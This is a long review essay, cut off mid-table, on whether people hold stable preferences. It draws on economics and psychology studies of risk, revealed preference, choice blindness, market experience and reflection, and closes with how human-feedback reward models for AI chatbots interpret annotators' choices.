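|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | Recreation, 0.66 | Work, 0.52 |
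| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | Smoking, 0.91 | Ethics, 0.18 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | Investment, 0.33 | Insurance, 0.21 |

By these estimates, about three quarters of the variance in a typical behavioural task is noise, which makes the tasks less reliable than questionnaires about people's moods. That noise could be most of the reason the five-year correlation for lottery choices is low. Dividing each five-year correlation by the corresponding reliability gives about 0.8 for both self-reports and tasks. The calculation is rough, because the figures come from different collections of studies, but it suggests that any lasting attitude the tasks measure is about as durable as the one people report. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found similar patterns of change for all three kinds of measure.

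So unstable lottery choices are weak evidence that people's attitudes to risk keep changing. But "noise" in this formula covers anything that differs between occasions, including a preference that someone constructs anew each time.

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk preference to 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin and retested 109 of them six months later. The average correlation between the two sessions was 0.68 for stated willingness to take risks, 0.65 for the frequency of risky behaviour and 0.46 for tasks. If people made independent random errors in each lottery task, combining the tasks into one score should partly cancel the errors and make the score more stable, but it was not much more stable. People may therefore have approached all the lottery tasks in a similar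 way on one day and in a different way six months later. Frey and colleagues suggest that people construct their preferences from whatever each task brings to mind, though 109 people are too few to settle the matter.

Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures have in common, and people's scores on it six months apart had a correlation of 0.85. The factor explained much of what people said about themselves and how often they took risks, but almost none of their behaviour in the tasks. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.08. Correcting for noise raised the correlations but did not eliminate the gap between tasks and self-reports. A person's choice between two lotteries is therefore a poor guide to how they would describe their attitude to risk.

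Frey and colleagues think people answer self-report questions by recalling typical episodes from their lives, so the stability of their answers reflects more than a fixed self-image. In research they cite on impulsivity, a related trait, self-reports had a correlation of about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew the participants, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. The self-reports therefore probably reflect something real. But they concern broad dispositions, like the general wants that Kivetz and colleagues think people bring to a shop. A person who is steadily "willing to take risks" may still have no settled ranking of two particular bets.

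Another weakness of reports of actual behaviour is that behaviour may not reflect preferences. Smoking is very stable, but smokers may continue because they are addicted, even if they would prefer to stop. And people can drive dangerously only if they have a car.

### How much taste has to change

A buyer may fail a GARP test because her tastes changed partway through the record. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, calculate the smallest change in taste that would explain the purchases. In their model, a person's utility at time t is

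v(q) + αₜ × (quantity of one good),

where q is everything she buys, v never changes, and αₜ raises or lowers her taste for one good. A lower α has the same effect on her purchases as a higher price. Adams and colleagues therefore express a change in taste as a "virtual price", the price that would have led someone with the original tastes to buy the same things.

The buyer who failed the test with apples and bread took four apples and two loaves when an apple cost 2 and a loaf cost 1, then two apples and four loaves when the prices were reversed. Suppose that by the second visit she liked apples less and behaved as if each one cost 2.5, its "virtual price", instead of 1. Her first bundle would then have cost 14 and her second 13, so she would not have turned down a cheaper bundle that she had earlier preferred. Any virtual price above 2 has this effect, so if her taste for apples is what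 changed, the amount she was willing to pay for one must have fallen by more than 1. But if her taste for bread changed instead, a rise of more than 1 in what she was willing to pay for a loaf would explain the purchases just as well.

Adams and colleagues prove that a change of taste for one good can explain any record of purchases, provided the person never buys the same amount of that good twice. An economist therefore cannot use such a record to disprove the model, and needs some other reason to think that tastes changed for apples but not for bread.

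They chose tobacco because there was independent evidence that tastes for it had changed. Using British household surveys from every second year between 1980 and 2000, they studied people who were 25 to 35 in 1980, grouped by education and how much they smoked. Tobacco became much more expensive, but price alone could not explain any group's purchases. Among light and moderate smokers, those with more education had turned against tobacco significantly more. Among heavy smokers, the difference by education was not significant, and in several years the tastes of less educated heavy smokers were not detectably different from 1980.

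Over roughly the same years, many more people learned that smoking causes heart disease. Stigler and Becker could say that smokers had learned how harmful cigarettes are and that their tastes had not changed. Adams and colleagues count the effect of this learning as a change in taste because their data include prices and quantities but not beliefs.

The surveys also questioned different people each time. For example, Adams and colleagues compare the heavy smokers of 1980 with those of 2000, and assume that changes in taste never alter who smokes more than whom. If one person quit smoking and another started, the group could look unchanged.

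### Following a population whose tastes may change

Surveys that follow the same people over time allow a different test. The dynamic random utility model lets each person draw a new utility function in every period, and the draws can be related to each other in any way. A population's purchases can contradict this model, although no single person's can, because the model requires that this month's mix of tastes not depend on this month's prices, even among people grouped by what they did last month.

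In the earlier example with apples and bread, random utility implied that the shares of shoppers buying from the inner third of each budget line cannot add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose the shares this month are 50 and 50 percent, so the population passes this test. Now split the shoppers into two halves by what they bought last month, when they all faced the same prices. If the shares are 70 and 60 percent in one half and 30 and 40 percent in the other, the first half fails because its shares add up to 130 percent, even though the two halves average to 50 and 50. Tastes that change from month to month cannot explain this, as long as the prices each shopper faces are unrelated to her tastes.

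Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, applied the model to 2,135 people who made a series of choices between pairs of lotteries online. No single fixed ordering could explain the choices of 8 percent of them, but the researchers could not reject the dynamic model for the group. The model includes random errors in judging a lottery's value as a special case, so those 8 percent did not necessarily have changing tastes. Errors are a more natural explanation than a lasting change of taste partway through a series of lottery questions.

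Household surveys contain errors because people misreport what they bought. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) describes a test that allows for these errors. Under this test, survey data from single-person households supported consistent utility maximisation over time, although an earlier test that ignored the errors had suggested otherwise. Some of what looks like changing taste in household data may therefore be misreporting.

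### Singles and couples

People's preferences seem likely to change when they move in with a partner. Economists often assume they don't, so that they can use single people's purchases to work out what each member of a couple wants. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests this assumption with Dutch, Russian and Spanish household surveys and rejects it in all three.

A couple's purchases show only what the two people chose together, so Hubner imagines replacing each partner with a single person of the same sex. He then checks whether two people with those singles' preferences, deciding jointly, could have made the couple's purchases. If partnered and single people had the same mix of preferences, there should be enough singles of each type to match every partner, but Hubner found that there were not.

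But none of this evidence comes from tracking the same people as they enter or leave relationships. Suppose that of 100 people, 60 prefer to spend their money on eating at home and 40 on going out. If 45 of the first group and 15 of the second find partners, 75 percent of partnered people prefer eating at home, compared with 37.5 percent of singles, even though nobody's preference has changed. The groups could also look identical even though many people had changed, if equal numbers switched in each direction when they found a partner.

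Hubner makes the point about sorting explicitly and defines stability as a property of the two populations. The rejection of stability is a good reason not to treat singles as stand-ins for people in couples. It doesn't show whether one person's preferences changed when she found a partner. Testing that would require records of her own choices before and after, and ideally those of similar people who stayed single.

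### The same patients in another session

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed the same people in *Moral Change or Noise?*, though only for a week or two. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patients' number of children, the years of life they would gain, their time spent waiting, and their drinking and criminal records. The researchers analysed data from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 decisions, usually about two days apart. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in a different layout each time.

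On average, participants departed from their own most common answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Someone who flipped a coin every time would score about 34 percent over three sessions and 38 percent over five. These figures are below 50 percent because nobody can depart from their own most common answer more than half the time. An average of 20 percent could therefore mean that everyone wavered somewhat, or that about half the participants were guessing and the rest never changed their answer.

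These figures also include repeats within the same session, when participants had little time to rethink their values. To look for slower change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's decisions in each session and compared the models' predictions for new pairs of patients. Agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew. Noise alone should reduce agreement equally at every interval, so this is some evidence that preferences changed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

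Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median:

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but weighted them differently |

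The first two groups simplified their decision rules. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, as Hoeffler and Ariely would expect, or grown tired. Keswani and colleagues suspect that the last group's decisions were more random, partly because it spent less time on them than the third group did. They report that the last group's weights moved further with each session, but their measure adds up the changes from all previous sessions, so it would rise even if someone's weights varied at random with no overall trend.

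The instability made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Some of this gap is expected, because the researchers chose people for the last group whose choices varied. Errors in this group also increased with the number of decisions since training, which is more informative because constant noise would not produce that increase. The increase was statistically significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested.

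A system that learns from these choices should arguably adapt when people reconsider what matters, but not when they choose differently because they are tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these causes using choices alone, even over several sessions, and also need to collect people's reasons. Their study asked lay people about imaginary patients, so doctors making real decisions might choose more consistently.

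### Whether choosing changes what people like

The choices participants make during such studies might also change their preferences. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each choose one of two to keep, and then had them rate everything again. They liked the chosen appliance more than before and the rejected one less. The standard explanation was that people play down the good points of something they rejected because remembering them causes discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance. Psychologists repeated this "free-choice" experiment for half a century.

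Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings of the chosen and rejected items would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman rates two toasters 5 each. Her true liking is 6 for A and 4 for B, but noise in her ratings has hidden the difference. When she chooses, she takes A 80 percent of the time. When she rates the toasters again, her ratings average 6 and 4. The chosen toaster therefore gains 2 points on the rejected one if she chose A and loses 2 if she chose B. Her liking for both toasters hasn't changed, but the average gain is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points, because her choice reflects a preference that the first ratings missed.

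Chen and Risen presented a general proof that fixed preferences lead to this result. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Fei Shi later showed that the proof needs stronger assumptions than Chen and Risen stated, but the problem with Brehm's design remains.

The remedy is a control group that rates the items twice before choosing. The choice comes too late to affect these ratings, so any spread in this group must come from the artefact. If the spread is 1.2 points in the control group and 1.6 among people who chose between the two ratings, choosing accounts for 0.4 points. Chen and Risen found a spread in their control group, as they predicted. But Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined 43 studies that removed the artefact and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The control may be too strict, because if people's liking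 drifts during a session, a choice made at the end will match the second ratings better than the first, which enlarges the spread in the control group.

Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan avoided the problem in another way in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010). They told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to choose one. No destinations appeared, so the choices could not reflect any preference. Participants still gave higher ratings afterwards to the places they believed they had chosen, but not to places a computer had chosen for them. In a later experiment, participants made ordinary hypothetical choices between destinations, and Sharot and colleagues still found an effect of choosing on ratings two and a half to three years later.

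A choice can therefore slightly shift a person's preferences towards the chosen option, which makes later choices more likely to match the first. Someone who picks one of two similar holidays almost at random may like it better as a result, and choose it again next year. Her two choices would agree, but this would not show that she had the preference before the first one.

### Defending a choice one did not make

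Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further and misled people about what they had chosen. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many justified their choice with features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness". (Others have since tried similar swaps on people who compare AI responses.)

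A person who doesn't notice a swap may still have had a preference. She may have preferred one face slightly and forgotten which, or trusted the experimenter more than her memory. Similarity between the faces is a less convincing explanation, because people did not detect more swaps when the two faces looked less alike. Some later experiments asked participants to choose again from the same pairs. After a swap, they more often picked the face they had originally rejected, so the false feedback had changed their choices, at least for a while.

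During the Swedish election campaign of 2010, Hall and colleagues asked voters which coalition they supported and what they thought about issues that divided the two. They secretly altered the answers so that each person appeared to belong to the other camp, then asked participants to explain them. According to *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), participants detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent accepted the resulting overall score. Afterwards, 48 percent were open to voting for the other coalition. That figure includes people who had been undecided from the start, and only about a tenth of participants switched from one side to the other. The researchers measured only intentions, so nobody knows how these people eventually voted.

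In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested how long people's attitudes stay changed after they are shown altered versions of their own answers. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers, so many did know their own opinions. But a week later, attitudes had still shifted towards the false answers, even among people who had only confirmed them. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for the altered answers.

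## Whether practice and reflection reveal a settled preference

Plott's discovered preference hypothesis holds that practice reveals preferences people already had. If false feedback can shift people's attitudes, that complicates the hypothesis, because feedback can then create preferences as well as correct mistakes. Economists have tested the hypothesis by studying experienced traders and by running the same market several times. Other researchers have tested the effect of reflection by showing people where their own choices conflict and asking whether they want to change them.

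### Traders and their possessions

In a typical exchange experiment, the researcher gives each participant a mug or a chocolate bar and offers to swap it for the other. The objects are assigned at random, so about half the participants should want to swap. Usually far fewer do, which economists call the endowment effect. Someone who would keep whichever object she received has no ranking of the two that is independent of what she owns.

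The economist John List looked for the endowment effect at sports card markets. In 2003 he reported that it was absent among the most experienced traders, who made at least six trades a month and had typically done so for years. In a 2004 study, experienced dealers also swapped mugs and chocolate bars about as freely as standard theory predicts. But people who part easily with their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011), List therefore chose who would get market experience, and found that experience alone can remove the effect.

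Card dealers presumably know no better than anyone else how much they like mugs, so their experience had probably taught them something about trading. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguished uncertainty about which object one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and suspected that the second matters more. They made some participants trade away what they owned several times. Afterwards, these participants were no longer reluctant to trade.

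This supports part of Plott's hypothesis, since unfamiliarity with a task evidently affects what people choose. But it doesn't show that experienced traders have a settled ranking of mugs and chocolate. If they all chose by tossing a coin, about half of them would swap, as the theory predicts. A better test would give the same trader a mug on one day and chocolate on another, and check whether she ends up with the same object both times.

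### Prices as corrections and as hints

People tend to demand more money for giving something up than they would pay to get it. This gap often shrinks when they trade in the same market repeatedly. *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) compares two explanations. Traders may be learning to act on preferences they already have, or their preferences may be adjusting to the prices they see, an effect the researchers call shaping.

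Shaping can narrow the gap even if people learn nothing about their own tastes. Suppose five people bid 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a mug in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The price is 8, above the median bid of 6. Five other people, who own mugs, ask for 8, 9, 12, 14 and 16. In a second-price selling auction, the lowest asker sells at the second-lowest ask, so the price is 9, below the median ask of 12. If everyone then moves halfway towards the last price in their own auction, the median bid rises to 7 and the median ask falls to 10.50. The gap between the medians shrinks from 6 to 3.50 because of the auctions' rules.

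If this is what happens, a different auction should have the opposite effect. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes such a case, in which Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler auctioned coffee mugs among groups of ten people. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest ask set the price, bids rose and asks fell with repetition. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest ask set it, bids fell and asks rose. It is hard to see how the participants could have been discovering what a mug was worth to them in both cases.

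The rival explanation, market discipline, is that people correct errors that lose them money. A buyer who values a mug at 7 but bids 9 might have to pay 8, and would then lower her bid. If she bids 3 and the price is 8, her bid is also wrong, but she loses nothing and has no reason to change it. Market discipline therefore predicts that errors will disappear from market prices, though not from everybody's bids. To test this, Loomes and colleagues looked at prices and at the traders whose bids set them, while controlling for shaping. The gap between buying and selling values shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not fade in the same way. If markets generally brought out consistent preferences, both anomalies should have faded.

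Preference reversals fade when experimenters exploit them. Loomes and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used people with inconsistent answers as "money pumps", draining their money through a series of trades. The participants soon became consistent and applied what they had learned to new bets. In one study, this learning also affected their choices between hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly learned to put a lower value on the bet with the large prize. But apart from confidence tricksters, few traders exploit consumers this way outside the laboratory.

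It is still unclear how much prices shape preferences. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, found that bids moved towards earlier prices, even though the experiment was designed so that those prices should not have affected what the goods were worth to bidders. But in auctions of sandwiches that carried some risk of food poisoning, List and Jason Shogren found only small effects of this kind, and none when bidders had fuller information about the sandwiches. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* reports little drift towards prices, but a strong tendency for people to lower their bids after a bad outcome. A moderate amount of trading eliminated the usual preference reversals. If the experiment had ended then, the market would have seemed to reveal consistent preferences, but further trading produced the opposite reversals.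 The bet with the large prize usually loses, so people who react to each loss may end up pricing it too low.

A fair test of Plott's hypothesis would give people different kinds of practice, and Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) come close to one in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* They manipulated the prices people expected and let different markets generate different prices, while separating these influences from market discipline. Both the expected prices and the market prices affected how much people said the goods were worth to them. So at least some of what people learn in a market depends on which market they were in.

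### Practice without feedback

People might also discover their preferences just by thinking about the same choice again. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested this with 308 people in Britain and Germany. They built 15 menus from seven lotteries and showed each menu five times. Participants received no feedback and could avoid or put off a choice at a small expected cost, so they weren't forced to state a preference they lacked.

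Between the first and last rounds, the share of participants whose choices fitted a single strict ordering nearly doubled, to 57.5 percent. The share whose choices also fitted expected utility theory nearly doubled too, to 40 percent. Participants also decided faster. The experiment involved no prices, so these changes cannot be explained by prices shaping people's preferences.

Only about a quarter of participants were consistent across all 75 decisions, even when the researchers allowed for indifference between some lotteries. Roughly a third or more were therefore consistent at the end but not throughout. They may have discovered a preference, as Plott would expect, or settled on a rule, such as taking the lottery with the best worst outcome. Those who became consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't, but cognitive ability could help people discover a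 preference or settle on a rule.

### Showing people their own contradictions

Reflection might reveal a settled preference even when practice does not, because people can consider two conflicting choices side by side. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical retirement investments. Some questions described the same investment in different ways, for instance as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same overall chances. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time. If she agreed, she could change either answer or both.

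The main results come from 237 students who returned two to four weeks later to repeat the experiment. The students revised 46 percent of their inconsistent answers but only 1.9 percent of the consistent answers they were asked to reconsider as a check. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of the possible cases, and intransitive choices from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. But violations of one principle of expected utility theory, that what might have happened under other circumstances shouldn't affect a choice, did not become less common. These violations may come from a wish to avoid regret.

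The check with consistent answers shows that students did not change their answers merely because someone asked. It doesn't rule out that they wanted to look consistent, since a student with that aim would also have left matching answers alone. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) used a better control. It gave 110 participants, mostly students, a set of rules and asked whether each rule should make choices for them. One rule was transitivity, which chooses A over C for someone who has chosen A over B and B over C. The set also included the opposite of each sensible rule, such as one that chooses C over A in the same case. Payment could depend on these decisions, so endorsing a rule just to please the experimenters could cost participants money.

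Participants accepted the sensible rules about 85 percent of the time and the opposite rules about 10 percent of the time. When they then chose between lotteries, those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted, and let them change their choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was. The table gives the percentage of violations that ended in each of these ways. The remaining few percent ended in some other combination.

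| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you pick X from three options, pick it from two of them | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Mixing both options with the same third lottery changes nothing | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Swapping a part that both options share changes nothing | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
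| Prefer better chances of more money | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

For the opposite rules, people changed their choices to match the rule in 20 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 35 percent. The 20 percent is a rough estimate of how often people obey a rule, however silly, just because they have accepted it. It is well below 47 percent, so many participants apparently regarded their original choices as mistakes.

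Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that people revised their choices to fit the sensible rule reliably more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about picking from three options. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the three-option rule, with smaller effects. The lack of a difference for "make the same choice every time" means little, because people broke the opposite of that rule only seven times. The rule about mixing is a more serious exception, because in Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment people changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases and to fit its opposite at the same rate.

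People may leave a conflict unresolved because they stand by both answers, but also because they don't understand it or are tired. The most popular rule was to prefer better chances of more money, yet people left about half of its violations in place, and few of them can have wanted worse chances. Nielsen and Rehbeck also found signs that people left more conflicts unresolved as the session went on.

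Choices swayed by a decoy break the rule about picking from three options, and some of the questions included a decoy lottery. The high rate of revision therefore suggests that many people wouldn't defend a choice that depended on a decoy. But it doesn't show which option they preferred all along, if either. The rule requires only that the two choices agree, so someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C, but B from a menu of A and B, can satisfy it by choosing A twice or B twice.

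### Three ways to spot a poor choice

When people don't correct themselves, economists sometimes try to identify their mistakes from outside. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of doing this in experiments with over 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, who knew the chooser's aims and could calculate perfectly, would have chosen differently. The term covers sensible shortcuts as well as blunders.

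In a typical question, a person chose between $25 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. In another version, the certain sum was $23. Across all such questions, someone who cared only about the average would take the certain sum half the time. In the main experiment, people who described the options before choosing took the certain sum 74 percent of the time. This caution could be a preference or a mistake.

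The first method checks whether people understand the options. Participants filled in a table of the possible prizes and the chance of winning each. Those who filled it in correctly took the certain sum 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who made an error, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why people choose the certain sum.

The second method is to ask people how confident they are. They took the certain sum 78 percent of the time when their confidence was at least 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 43 percent of the time when it was lower. This suggests that taking the gamble would be the mistake.

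The third method is to look for the same behaviour in a task that has a right answer. Bernheim and colleagues replaced the 80 percent chance of $30 with a certain payment of "0.8 × $30", so that people only had to work out which sum was larger. People still favoured the simple sum 64 percent of the time, which suggests that the cautious choice is the mistaken one.

The second and third methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour, and follow-up experiments suggest that neither is reliable. When people explained their low confidence about risky choices, half the time the main reason was that the option they had chosen was risky. They may have doubted that they would win, not that they had chosen well. The main reason implied a poor decision in only 22 percent of cases. Many people also apparently thought that the sums involved risk. When the researchers made it clearer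 that the sums did not, the bias towards the simple sum became much weaker, but caution about real gambles persisted.

Checking people's understanding is safer, but it misses many mistakes. In the task with a right answer, people who had described both options correctly made about a quarter of the wrong choices. Bernheim and colleagues also doubt that anyone can prove that a person's aims are mistaken. If someone knows all the health risks of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, there is no further fact to show her.

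### One choice and several sets of values

All these methods have to separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is never enough to separate the two. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system observes behaviour and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to how much the person values each action in each situation.

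They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) equals what she actually does. Suppose she always takes A when she can have A or B. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | A |
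| Takes A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | A |

In the first row she is rational and likes A, in the second she is perfectly anti-rational and dislikes it, and in the third she wants nothing and acts out of habit. Watching her for longer doesn't help the analyst choose between the rows. If she takes C over D tomorrow, the analyst can add a high reward for C in the first row, a low one in the second and another habit in the third. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, and the problem remains even then.

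If rewards can be anything from −1 to 1 and someone who wants to help her knows nothing about them, giving her A could be 2 points worse than giving her B. Choosing between them by coin toss would limit the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

The natural reply is that the first row is the simplest explanation. To test it, they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. But a program for the first row becomes a program for the second if we put a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the rewards. If the original is 1,000 characters long, the new one is scarcely longer. (Someone could invent a programming language in which it is much longer, so the result applies only to languages that handle such basic operations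 briefly.)

Favouring the simplest pair may even mean rejecting the true one. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the three in the table need almost nothing more. A realistic account also has to specify her biases, for example how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine and how much for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, informally and without a proof, that this takes a great deal of extra information, which behaviour alone doesn't supply.

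If a buyer would pay $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and $56 after a high one, the high number may have led her to overpay, or the low one may have made her miss a bargain. Her behaviour fits both accounts, so choosing between them requires assumptions that we bring to the evidence. We need such assumptions even to reject the absurd idea that people pursue the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people who agree about each other's mistakes must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

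One useful assumption is that a person chooses the same way whether or not we know what she wants. Suppose we offer her $10 or $5 and assume she wants more money. If she takes the $10, she isn't using the planner in the second row, and if she uses the same planner for A and B, she likes A. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated agents that had various biases. Their program either learned how an agent planned from tasks with known rewards or started by assuming that the agent was close to rational. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact model of planning with a learned approximation.

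A model of how a person chooses can be useful without being exactly right. But Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2022 that a tiny error in the model can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the rewards inferred from the person's choices. They also found conditions under which the error in the rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Even then, we would need some evidence besides the person's choices that the model is nearly right.

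### Welfare without a settled preference

Economists who advise governments have to say what is good for people who choose inconsistently. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule, under which X is better than Y for a person if she never chooses Y when X is available. If her choice between them depends on circumstances that shouldn't matter, the rule doesn't rank them.

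Under the rule, the keyboard buyer is better off with the keyboard than with $10, because she would pay that much for it after either number. She is better off with $60 than with the keyboard. The rule doesn't rank the keyboard against sums between $16 and $56, so a policymaker can't use it to decide whether buying the keyboard for $30 would be good for her. The rule avoids judgments that her choices don't support, but it is often unhelpful, and the more easily context influences people, the fewer options it can rank.

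Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to narrow the gap by setting aside choices that a person made under a misunderstanding. The remaining choices are the "welfare-relevant domain". If we had evidence that the high number had misled the buyer, we could ignore what she did after seeing it and conclude that the keyboard is worth $16 to her. Benjamin and colleagues regard their procedure as an application of this idea, counting only the choices people make after reconsidering. But the confidence and arithmetic tests conflict, which shows how much the answer can depend on how we decide which choices to ignore.

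In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the attempt to find people's true preferences by removing errors from their choices. They argue that economists who do this assume that coherent preferences lie underneath, as though each of us were a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They discuss a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Economists often treat at least one of these choices as an error. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer with the same psychology but unlimited powers of attention and reasoning. She might still want cake more when it is in front of her. She would have made no mistake in logic and overlooked nothing, so correcting her errors would not produce a preference independent of the display.

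The objection applies when an economist claims to know which choice shows what the cafeteria customer really wants. It does not defeat the cautious rule, which leaves cake and fruit unranked. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that economists can use purified preferences without believing in an inner agent. As Benjamin and colleagues report, Hausman treats them as an account of what matters most to a person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". That works for someone who looks at her two choices and says that one was a mistake, but it helps less with the cafeteria customer, who may affirm the cake on Monday and the fruit on Tuesday.

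Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give people rather than by whether they satisfy a purified preference. On this view, a cafeteria that adds fruit to a counter of cakes helps its customers, whatever they choose. But a manager who already sells both still has to decide which to put at the front, and counting opportunities doesn't help with that decision.

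## What human feedback on AI responses measures

AI developers decide which of a chatbot's possible answers to favour by asking people which answers they like better and training on the results. If those people have settled preferences about the answers, the training data record them; otherwise, the data may record little more than how someone reacted to a particular screen at a particular time.

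### From a click to a reward

To predict which of two responses an annotator will choose, a reward model gives each response a score r. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with σ as the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. If the chosen response scores 1.10 higher, the predicted probability is 75 percent and the loss is 0.29. If it scores 1.10 lower, the loss is 1.39. When three quarters of annotators choose A over B, the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.56 if A scores 1.10 higher. A gap of 3 would raise the average to 0.80, because the loss would be much larger whenever an annotator chose B. With enough judgements of each pair, a reward model would therefore learn how often people choose each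 response, as well as which one they choose more often.

But standard practice treats one judgement per pair as enough, as Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions*. The model then has to use other people's judgements of similar pairs to estimate how often people would choose each response. This works if the annotators are interchangeable and their errors are independent. A single click doesn't show whether the annotator would make the same choice tomorrow, whether most people would agree with her, or whether she cared at all. Ratings have the same limitation, since developers can turn them into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the chosen one.

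Developers also assume that when annotators disagree, pooling their judgments recovers the right answer. Other researchers had already challenged this, because annotators may disagree because they hold different values rather than because some are mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues test whether annotators have preferences at all and whether the task captures them.

### Rating the same answer twice

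They divide annotators' responses into four kinds. The examples in the table come from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,500 people talked with chatbots and rated the chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. Each row shows one person's ratings of the same answer on different occasions.

| Kind of response | Example | Ratings | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
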